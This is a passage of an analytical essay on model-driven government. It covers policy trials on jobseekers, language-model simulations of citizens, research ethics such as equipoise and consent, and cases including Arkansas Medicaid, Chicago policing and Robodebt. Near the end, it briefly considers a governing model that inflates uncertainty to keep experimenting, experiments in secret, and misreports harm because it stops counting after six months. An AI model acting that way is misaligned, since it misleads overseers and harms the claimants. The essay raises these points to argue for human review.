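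The Swiss trial allowed an unusually direct check of this method. An earlier study had used past records to predict that better placement would raise refugees' employment in their third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points. In the trial, the closest comparable gain was 4.6 points. Bansak and colleagues give several reasons for the shortfall. The real system had to place people as they arrived, rather than a whole year's arrivals at once, and had to keep to quotas by nationality that the earlier study ignored. It also used fewer facts about each person.

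The model's predictions were much closer for the policy the government used. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, it predicted that the share of months in work would rise by 3.0 percentage points, and the trial found a rise of 3.9. It also predicted a gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial found no clear effect. The researchers attribute this error to the model having learned from the job market before the pandemic. They retrained it about every three months, but complete three-year results existed only for people who had arrived at least three years earlier. They suggest using outcomes that appear sooner, so that such systems can update faster. This would bring back the risk seen with scheme C, which looked best at six months and worst after a year.

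### Natural experiments and simulations

In a natural experiment, an accident or an administrative rule splits similar people into groups without a planned trial. If everyone aged 50 or over goes on B, for example, researchers can compare jobseekers aged 49 with those aged 50. They learn about people around that age, but little about 25-year-olds. Researchers can also compare places that adopt a policy with places that don't, before and after the change, as recent studies of school phone bans have done.

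Bansak and colleagues cite a large body of such evidence showing that where refugees first live affects their employment for years. Much of it relies on placements that authorities made without trying to match people to local jobs. A model that always chose the canton with the best predicted outcome would remove this element of chance, just as a model would remove disagreement between judges. Natural experiments also avoid only the additional harm of a new trial, because somebody has already lived under the worse policy.

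Simulations can test a policy before anyone lives under it, but hand-built ones such as the AI Economist can show only the responses their designers included. Researchers have therefore tried replacing hand-built agents with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave.

### Language models as stand-ins for citizens

In silicon sampling, a language model answers questions as if it were a particular kind of person, such as a woman in her thirties. Researchers repeat this for thousands of invented people to produce a synthetic population. To test a policy, they describe it to half of this population and compare that half's answers with the other half's.

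The most encouraging evidence is in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. But the predictions systematically exaggerated the size of the effects, and the correlations were lower for 15 larger studies. A model that ranks policies correctly but exaggerates their benefits could lead a government to adopt one that isn't worth its cost.

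Realistic answers are also weak evidence that a simulation has predicted a policy's effect correctly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used language models to simulate the answers of 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models reproduced individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions did, but their estimates of the experiment's effects were wrong by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

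When the researchers chose the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, the estimated effects became worse in eight of nine cases. Errors were largest for people's behaviour. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 among one model's simulated people. The jobseeker model has to predict whether people will attend a scheme and find work, so errors about behaviour matter more there than errors about opinions. Li and Ji used small, older language models, and newer ones may do better.

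Other tests found that the simulations' accuracy varies by topic. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave language models some of each Taiwanese respondent's answers and had them predict others. They were right 52% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 67% on party politics to 23% on sovereignty. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that a synthetic population can match the human answers to each question separately, even though its simulated people give combinations of answers that no human gave. Such a population could include the right numbers of ill people and parents but too few ill parents, so a simulation that used it might not reveal that a scheme fails them.

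Language models have so far been poor at imitating particular individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of models given rich information about each person. Training on past experiments helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which brought its simulated answers in new studies closer to the human ones. This approach still needs real experiments to train on.

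A language model can also forecast a policy's effect directly, without simulating citizens. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple forecast based on the average effect in the other papers.

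For a yes-or-no outcome such as employment, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points when about half of people are in work. A forecast this accurate would usually identify B as better if the true gap were 10 points, but could easily pick the wrong scheme if it were 2. The average error was higher, equivalent to about 4.9 points, because a few papers had very large errors. Vivalt also found that the models' uncertainty estimates were useful. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results actually contained between 75% and 83%.

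Vivalt warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. A new national policy could be harder, especially if nothing like it appears in the training data. She suggests directing research towards effects whose forecasts are uncertain. For a government, this could mean using forecasts to discard obviously bad schemes and testing only the rest on people.

Predictions can also reduce the number of people a trial needs, without replacing the trial. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, regard simulated respondents as unreliable substitutes for people, but use model predictions to supplement human data. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) takes a similar approach. The office would predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work before the trial, then use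 the predictions to adjust the results for some of the ordinary differences between people. Because a lottery decides who goes on which scheme, bad predictions make the method less useful but needn't bias the comparison.

How much smaller the trial can be depends on how well the predictions match real outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the predictions would account for a quarter of the variation, and the trial would need about 289 people on each scheme instead of 385. The exploratory harm, meaning how many fewer people find work than if everyone had gone on B, would fall from 38 to 29. With a correlation of 0.20, the figure for digital twins, the trial would still need about 370 people on each scheme, and the harm would be about 37.

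## Whether the harm could be justified as training data

If the two schemes are tested on 770 people, about 38 fewer people find work than if everyone had been on the better scheme. If a million jobseekers are left on the worse one, 100,000 fewer do. A defender of model-driven government could argue more generally that every policy, including doing nothing, leaves some people worse off than another policy would have. An untested policy usually harms more people than a tested one, and nobody notices because there is no comparison group. On this view, since governments can't avoid harming people, the best government is the one that learns most from the harm, and a government using a model to record every outcome and keep revising its policies would learn more than any ministry.

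Michelle Meyer, an American research ethicist, defends part of this argument. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, says that organisations with captive audiences, including governments, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* quotes her as saying that many attributes bring people to power, but "magically knowing in advance what does and doesn't work is not one of ..."

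Existing governments often introduce programmes without testing them first. BMJ's *Unnatural experiments* (2019) notes that most evaluation of public programmes happens after the fact and without randomisation, sometimes because the programme is urgent. Norwegian agencies surveyed for *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* found it easier to roll out a programme on a large scale, even with uncertain effects, than to phase it in so that researchers could study it.

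The claim that every policy harms someone is questionable because harm depends on what we compare the policy with. If all jobseekers are already on scheme A, the 385 people who stay on A during the trial get what they would have got anyway, and the 385 on B gain. The 38 jobs are lost only compared with a world where the office already knew that B was better. But if everyone is already on B, the same trial moves 385 people to A, which is worse. The number of lost jobs is the same in both cases, but the second trial is much harder to defend.

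A government that learns also doesn't always do better. It has to measure the right thing and act on what it learns. If it measures success by counting jobs at six months, correcting the model's mistakes would lead it to put everyone on scheme C. And if old records or a forecast could have answered the question, the harm was unnecessary. Even when all of this goes well, the argument shows only that the total outcome is better, not that the government may impose the harm on the particular people who suffer it.

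### Objections to testing acceptable policies

One reply is that people who object to policy experiments are confused. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that the director would print it on every doctor's badge, others that the director would put it on posters in every treatment room, and the rest that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

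Every patient in the experiment would have got either a badge or a poster, and people who saw those options separately mostly accepted them. The researchers found a similar pattern in most of the other areas they tried. These are the shares of participants who called each decision inappropriate:

| Subject | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
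| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Relief of extreme poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Healthcare professionals reacted much as the public did. In four of the experiments, the researchers coded people's written reasons. Of those who had read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody in those stories had asked for consent either.

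Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Then 30% would object to a dessert with dairy and 30% to one with peanuts, but 60% would object to an experiment that hands out the two desserts at random. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, estimating how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less. Those estimated ratings averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiment, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. The table fits their explanation fairly well. For retirement plans, the objections to the two policies add up to 38.8%, slightly more than the 36.8% who objected to the experiment.

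That explanation is incomplete. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test below the policy they liked less. One of these scenarios compared two approved drugs known only as A and B, which gave people no reason to prefer either. About 24% of people objected to the test while accepting both policies. However, 37% ranked the test best of the three options.

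Later researchers disagreed about how general the effect is. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Christian Elbæk and two colleagues found it again when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not when they changed the wording and gave people more ways to respond. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the new versions changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change removed the effect.

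Either way, public unease is weak evidence that a particular experiment is wrong. But this helps justify a governing model's experiments only when they compare policies that people would accept for everyone. A model left to explore freely would also try policies that people would reject, such as stopping benefits at the first missed appointment. Meyer and colleagues also warn that policymakers who expect objections may experiment in secret, and a model that already writes every jobseeker's letter could easily do so.

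### Policy equipoise

In medicine, the principle of clinical equipoise holds that a trial of two treatments is fair only if experts honestly disagree about which is better. The usual justification is that doctors owe each patient the best available care. A benefit office doesn't have a doctor's relationship with its claimants, so the principle needs a different justification if it is to cover policy.

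In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, the philosopher Douglas MacKay argues that governments owe their residents certain goods, such as security, education and health care, and therefore owe them the best proven policy for providing these goods. That policy must respect people's rights, and the government must be able to sustain it in the long term if it raises and shares its money justly. Under his principle of policy equipoise, a trial may give a group something other than this policy only if experts know that the alternative is better or reasonably disagree about whether it is.

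The principle sets a floor based on what people are owed, which may be more than they have. The philosopher Rebecca Kukla had already proposed that every group in a trial should get at least the care that people in the region ought to have. She based this on a researcher's duty not to keep participants from care they are entitled to. MacKay objects that such a duty doesn't protect people who couldn't get the care anyway, since the researcher takes nothing away from them. A government's duty is stronger because it must provide the care, so it can't justify giving a town an inferior clinic in a trial on the grounds that the town never had one.

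New York's Homebase programme helped households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, moving costs and legal referrals. Between June and September 2010, the city chose at random which applicants would get this help. Critics said that Homebase already worked. Under MacKay's principle, the trial was fair if experts really disagreed about whether it did. If they already knew that it worked and the city could have afforded it for all the applicants, refusing some of them was wrong, however useful the data.

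3ie's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* explains that equipoise is appealing because, if informed people disagree about which policy is best, nobody in the trial can be expected in advance to be worse off. Picchio's *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics* defends MacKay's version of the principle for trials in poorer countries. But a purely model-driven government would struggle to apply the principle, because it has a model that gives a probability rather than a community of experts who could disagree.

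Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to B being 10 points better than A, and a 10% probability to A being 10 points better. A woman it sends to A then has an expected chance of work 8 points lower than she would have on B. If the odds were even, her expected chance would be the same on either. Somewhere between 50% and 90%, the uncertainty stops being a good enough reason to put her on A, but that threshold can't be determined from the employment data.

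The principle also limits how long the model may explore. Once everyone knew B was better, the model could no longer keep 5% of people on A in case conditions changed, unless there was good reason to think they had.

"Better" is ambiguous. MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, asks whether a policy is superior if experts expect it to do better on one outcome but are uncertain about others. A related problem arises in the jobseekers' case even without uncertainty, because experts could agree that B helps the majority and harms the minority but still disagree about whether it is better than A. A model that treated this disagreement as uncertainty could keep experimenting indefinitely.

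### Experimenting without consent

Equipoise protects people from a bad deal, but it doesn't require their consent. Ontario's basic income pilot raised a single person's income to at least $16,989 a year and enrolled only people who gave informed consent. Yet Ontario could have introduced the same payments by law without anyone's individual consent. In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti set out to explain why a pilot should need more consent than a law.

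MacKay and Chakrabarti start from the view of three bioethicists, Luke Gelinas, Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller, that consent protects a person's right to run her own life. Research that doesn't intrude on this right may not need consent. A hospital can compare two disinfectant soaps without asking its patients, because they have no right to choose which soap it uses. MacKay and Chakrabarti reason that individual residents have no right to decide welfare policy either, so a government may experiment without consent if it has the right to rule over that area of policy and if collecting the data doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. On this account, the benefit office could assign jobseekers to A or B by lottery, but would still need their permission to take blood samples for the study.

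Gelinas and his co-authors would also require that asking for consent be impracticable, partly because consent promotes trust in research. MacKay and Chakrabarti do not consider this condition morally necessary, though they see practical reasons for keeping it in regulations. They point out that a government can inform people in other ways, such as by publishing the details of the experiment.

Their conclusion depends on the government already having the right to rule. They assume that many liberal democracies have it because of their procedures, though they acknowledge that other philosophers disagree. We can't assume the same of a purely model-driven government, because its right to rule is part of what is in dispute. The value of the data doesn't give it that right. A private company could learn just as much by running the same lottery, but this wouldn't entitle it to order jobseekers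 onto schemes. Even a government with the right to rule has duties of justice, so it may not treat people badly just because it doesn't need their consent.

### Who pays for the lesson

Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means is the most familiar objection to sacrificing some people to gain knowledge that helps others. It doesn't rule out every trial. A jobseeker assigned to A when it is as likely to work as the alternative gets a reasonable attempt at finding her a job, and the office also learns from the result. But the office has a better option for the woman who loses 8 points, and withholds it for the sake of people who will register later. She could agree to this as a gift to them, but assigning her to A without her consent treats her merely as a means.

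MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, notes that a lottery also distributes benefits, because people in different groups often get different amounts of help. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* reports that giving money to only one of two equally poor households is hard to justify, and that in trials in Kenya and South Africa some people who were left out thought the division unfair. A lottery is a reasonable way to share out help when there isn't enough for everyone, but when there is enough, the people who get nothing go without only so that researchers have a comparison.

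It also matters how widely the risk is spread. If the office draws the 385 people for scheme A from a million jobseekers, each has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of selection, and all of them can benefit from what the office learns. If it draws them from a single town with 2,000 jobseekers, the chance is about 1 in 5, and people elsewhere get most of the benefit. A model that learns continuously would make this worse. If it ran 1,000 such trials a year, it would put people on the worse option 385,000 times. If those trials were spread over a million people, most would be affected once or not at all. If they fell on 50,000 long-term claimants, each would get the worse option nearly eight times a year on average. Together the trials would make these claimants' lives intolerable, even though each trial could pass an ethical review on its own.

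Harm from these experiments is likely to fall mostly on people on benefits unless the law prevents it. The government controls their income and keeps detailed records about them, so they are the easiest people to experiment on. They are also less able than a company or a wealthy taxpayer to hire a lawyer and object.

### Mistakes that teach something

All these arguments concern exploratory harm, which a government plans. The training-data argument is much weaker for error harm, such as the 100,000 jobs lost when the model mistakenly put everyone on A. Nobody chose that loss in order to learn from it, and a small trial would have taught the government more, so almost none of the damage was needed for learning.

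If learning from a mistake could excuse it, bigger mistakes would be easier to excuse because they produce more records. Nobody thinks this way about Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued unlawful debts to welfare recipients, although governments can learn a good deal from it. A useful test of any error is whether the government could have justified the same act beforehand as an experiment. Putting a million people on an untested scheme with no comparison group would have failed that test in every respect.

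The government still has a duty to learn from the error. Throwing away the records of people who lost work would make others more likely to suffer in the same way, and many victims want some assurance that this won't happen. But the government acquires this duty by doing harm, like the duty to apologise or pay compensation, and carrying it out doesn't cancel the original wrong.

A model could blur the distinction between a planned trial and an accidental failure without anyone intending to deceive, because it stores both in the same way, as a person, a policy and an outcome. If officials later describe the failure as "data for the next version", no one could disprove this from the model's records. A government can prevent this by publishing, before each trial starts, what it wants to learn and whom it will expose, so that any harm outside those limits counts as an error.

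### Cutting off water in Nairobi

A trial in Nairobi, which researchers reported in 2020, caused an outcry even though it was planned from the start. Economists worked with the city's water company in poor settlements where many landlords hadn't paid their bills. The company chose at random which landlords would get a warning, then cut off the water of those who still didn't pay. Payments rose sharply. The researchers reported no detectable effect on tenants' access to water or mental wellbeing nine months later.

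The trial had a reasonable defence. The company could already disconnect customers for non-payment, it needed revenue to maintain the supply, and nobody could be sure that threats would work. If the only question was how to collect bills, experts were probably in equipoise.

But the tenants lost their water over money their landlords owed. Kenya's constitution gives everyone a right to clean and safe water in adequate quantities, and MacKay's floor covers only policies that respect people's rights. Uncertainty about revenue doesn't settle whether the company may cut off a family that has paid its rent. The reassuring results don't settle it either, because the researchers couldn't have known them in advance, and an average measured nine months later can miss a family that spent a week carrying water from elsewhere. A model set to maximise revenue would be even less likely to register that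 family's hardship.

### Research rules and Arkansas's work requirement

American rules on research ethics may not cover such experiments. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule normally require an ethics board to review federally funded research on people, and researchers to obtain informed consent. They follow the Belmont Report of 1979, which based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence (maximising benefits and minimising harms) and justice. But the regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to generalisable knowledge. An office that tests two schemes only to improve its own service may fall outside that definition, even if it assigns people by lottery, as a university might.

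The regulations also exempt projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves to study or improve a public benefit programme, including changes to how people obtain benefits or how much they receive. The agency has to list the project publicly before it begins, but it doesn't need an ethics board's review or the participants' consent. There is a case for this, since a government that can change a benefit by law shouldn't need a consent form from every claimant before testing the change. But the exemption leaves the people most dependent on the state with some of the weakest protection.

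Publications from other countries can omit the same information. BMJ describes a trial in Mexico that used 74 pairs of areas around health facilities. One area in each pair got health insurance and better facilities, while the other got nothing new. The published account mentions neither an ethics committee nor informed consent. The researchers may have had one or both, but readers can't check.

The American research exemption expressly covers demonstration projects in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For these projects, Section 1115 of the Social Security Act allows the federal government to waive some Medicaid rules that states normally can't change. In 2018, the government allowed Arkansas to require many adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activities. People who failed to comply for three months lost their coverage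 for the rest of the year. More than 18,000 people lost coverage within a few months. Health researchers who conducted a survey found no increase in employment, and estimated that over 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

Officials presented work requirements as a way to learn. LPE Project's *The dark side of the ‘data-driven’* quotes a federal letter that required states to commission independent evaluations, test hypotheses and find comparison groups. It argues that such research can lend legitimacy to a policy even when its supporters don't care whether it works and will respond to failure by blaming the design and proposing another. It also cites a Senate report that expected demonstration projects to cover less than a whole state. Arkansas applied its rule statewide, phasing people in by age group, although a pilot in a few communities could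 have revealed the same paperwork problems.

A federal court struck down the approval in March 2019, and an appeals court agreed in February 2020. The judges found that the government hadn't properly considered how many people would lose coverage, though providing coverage is a central purpose of Medicaid. The Supreme Court later set aside the appeals ruling as moot, without deciding who was right. In July 2025, Congress made work requirements national law. States that extended Medicaid to more low-income adults must generally apply the requirements to those adults by January 2027, with exemptions for groups such as parents of young children.

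In Arkansas, 18,000 people lost their insurance in a project whose official purpose was to find out what would happen, and Congress approved a much larger version despite the main findings. Congress was entitled to weigh the evidence differently, and supporters can argue that better reporting systems will avoid the same errors. But a government can justify harm by what it learns only if it says beforehand which results would make it stop.

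### Police tools as uncontrolled experiments

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that police forces run an experiment whenever they adopt an unproven surveillance tool to see whether it works. The forces often don't claim to be experimenting. They expose people to the tool's mistakes but omit what makes an experiment useful, such as a clear hypothesis, a fixed procedure and a measure of success.

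From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police used a model to score people from 1 to 500 on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. It scored everyone arrested in the city over a four-year period, including people who had not been convicted. Officers visited some people with high scores to warn them about future violence. These visits were supposed to include offers of help, but 280 people with scores were arrested in 2016 and only 26 attended a meeting about social services. An evaluation of the first version in 2013 found no apparent reduction in gun violence. The department then used four more versions without evaluating any of them.

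Chicago also paid for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects possible gunshots and alerts the police. Between January 2020 and May 2021, officers found evidence of a gun offence in 9.1% of their responses to its alerts. The city's inspector general found that some officers treated an area's history of alerts as grounds for stopping people there. The city renewed the contract in August 2021, around the time of the inspector general's report.

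From 2011 to 2019, the Los Angeles police used a points system to select "chronic offenders". A person got one point for each recent contact with the police. An officer could therefore raise someone's score by stopping him again, and the higher score justified more attention. The programme's goal changed over time and its data were unreliable, so the city's inspector general couldn't tell whether it had worked.

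The training-data argument is especially weak here. The police learned little from the harm to residents, and they carried on where the evidence was discouraging. Most of the harm fell on Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods that already had reasons to distrust the police. A model might at least have kept proper records, as a supporter of model-driven government could argue, but the Los Angeles scores show that a system can generate plenty of data that mainly reflect its own actions.

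If these programmes are called experiments, a city could respond by adding a hypothesis and a comparison group while continuing to stop the same people for no good reason. Joh anticipates this by asking reviewers to decide first whether a test on the community is justified. She also wants police to define how they will use the tool and collect the data, evaluate the tool afterwards, and stop using it if it fails.

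### When the argument holds

The training-data argument works for a limited set of planned trials. There must be real uncertainty about which option is better, and no less harmful way to resolve it. Nobody may receive less than they are already owed, so the model couldn't cut a guaranteed benefit of £400 to £200 to test whether hunger makes people look harder for work. The risk must be spread fairly among the people who stand to gain from the result, with a limit on how often any one person can be selected.

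Independent reviewers also have to assess the trial before it starts. They need to know how many people it will expose, what the model will measure and what would end the trial early. For scheme B, the rule might be to stop after two serious injuries or once the evidence clearly favours either scheme. The model must not be able to relax this rule because the results are interesting.

People who draw the worse option should get compensation. The office can't identify the 38 people who would have found work on B, so it would have to pay all 385 who went on A. If a lost job is worth £10,000, the total is £380,000, or about £990 each. This is cheap for a government that stands to gain 100,000 jobs. Applying the same rule to error harm would cost £1 billion for the million people mistakenly put on A, which would give the treasury a strong reason to test first. But money can't make up for every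 injury, so compensation doesn't justify a trial that breaks the other conditions.

A model could check some of these conditions itself by counting the people it has exposed, calculating the chance that each option is better, and stopping when a number reaches its limit. Software might do this more reliably than a department that has just signed a $33 million contract. But the model would judge its uncertainty from its own estimates, which were wrong in the first round, when it rated A above B. An objective that rewarded learning would also reward the model for finding uncertainty everywhere. And because the model stopped counting harms after six months, it could report that scheme C had harmed nobody.

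A second model could review the first, but if both learned from the same records, they would probably miss the same injuries. If they learned from different records and disagreed, someone would have to decide which to rely on. Neither could determine from employment data whether a tenant is entitled to water or how much risk a jobseeker should bear for strangers. The government could write answers to such questions into the reviewing model, but people would have to choose those answers, and new trials would keep producing cases they hadn't considered.

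The reviewers therefore have to include people with the power to refuse a trial, which means the government could not be purely model-driven. Human review would slow the model down, but the reviewers could approve routine comparisons, such as two wordings of the same letter, in batches and focus on trials that could leave someone without an income or a home.

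## From a model's output to an enforced decision

A prediction that a jobseeker has probably broken the rules becomes coercive when a government treats it as enough to create a debt, impose a fine or stop a payment, and leaves her to get the decision reversed. During the 2010s, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all ran systems that did some of this, and tens of thousands of people in each place faced accusations or demands they didn't deserve.

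### How an average became a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, in a scheme called Robodebt, the government used tax records to look for people who had declared too little income. Employers had reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year, so the software divided the total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

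Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefit. To calculate the debt, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a simplified version of the real rules.

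| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | A$0 | A$50 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt is A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435, though she owes nothing. The tax record and her own reports are both accurate, so the whole error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

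Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a year much like this. She worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, and the software spread her wages over the whole year. Few claimants had the steady income that averaging relied on. Research for the later public inquiry, described on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, found that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable incomes across the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments.

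### From the letter to the bank account

For years before Robodebt, the government compared benefit and tax records, and a mismatch started an inquiry. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. By late 2016, Robodebt was sending out 20,000 letters a week, and its designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible.

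A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later reconstructed the process. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the burden of proof moved to the claimant. She had to go online and explain a discrepancy that could be five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

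In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If someone didn't reply, the software applied the average and created a debt, even if the letter had gone to an old address. Replying did not always prevent this. Some people logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

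By law, the 10% penalty added to the debt required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, but the commission found no sign that anyone had considered this. The department then deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors or took tax refunds. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, but the debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so most had little idea what to appeal against.

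### Four years of warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, the department responsible for welfare policy received advice from its lawyers that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. A note to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards left out averaging and claimed that no new law was needed.

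Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average alone couldn't prove that anyone had been overpaid. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging everybody else's income. An appeal would have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal, but the department didn't appeal. The public couldn't read the original decisions because the tribunal published none from the lower level. In August 2018, a law firm sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised.

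Two claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. The government settled the second case, Amato's, in November, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had concluded that averages couldn't establish a debt without other evidence. It announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone.

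Robodebt therefore received plenty of feedback, but a successful appeal changed only one person's record. Nobody had set up a way for the tribunal's decisions to change the formula, so claimants who felt unable to appeal got no benefit from the dozens of earlier appeals that had succeeded on exactly the same point.

### Refunds and consequences

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020, it had counted roughly 470,000 wrongly issued debts and promised to cancel them and refund the money. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, mostly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. Justice Bernard Murphy called the affair "a massive failure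 of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful.

The royal commission obtained over 958,000 documents and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In July 2023, it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Claimants used the new evidence to challenge the first settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement, worth A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015, ministers had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

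About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, fewer than the 433,000 who had received false debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets aside A$475 million for compensation, of which A$71.25 million would go to the company that financed the case. That would leave an average of about A$3,200 per registered person. People who had repaid a false debt could choose a fixed sum, provisionally between A$750 and A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, capped at A$50,000 for personal injury. Relatives could claim for psychiatric illness if a false debt had contributed to someone's death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the debts were issued.

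Consequences for officials have been limited. In 2024, an inquiry found that Renée Leon, who headed the department from 2017 to 2020, had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as minister and later became prime minister.

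The anti-corruption commission didn't refer anyone for criminal charges. Kyabram Free Press quotes its explanation that key admissions in the investigation can't be used in a criminal court. The commission had at first refused to investigate, but it reversed that decision after its inspector found that the commission's head had ties to one of the six officials and hadn't adequately withdrawn from the decision-making.

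### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's system went further than Robodebt by finding people guilty of fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter, including weeks when she was out of work and had correctly claimed benefits. The system then sent her a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account she no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud.

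The penalty could be four times the disputed money, so a person wrongly accused of taking US$3,000 could owe US$15,000 before interest. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later admitted it had failed to have anyone check the computer's conclusions and had made matters worse by imposing the penalties automatically. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, and many therefore couldn't appeal in time.

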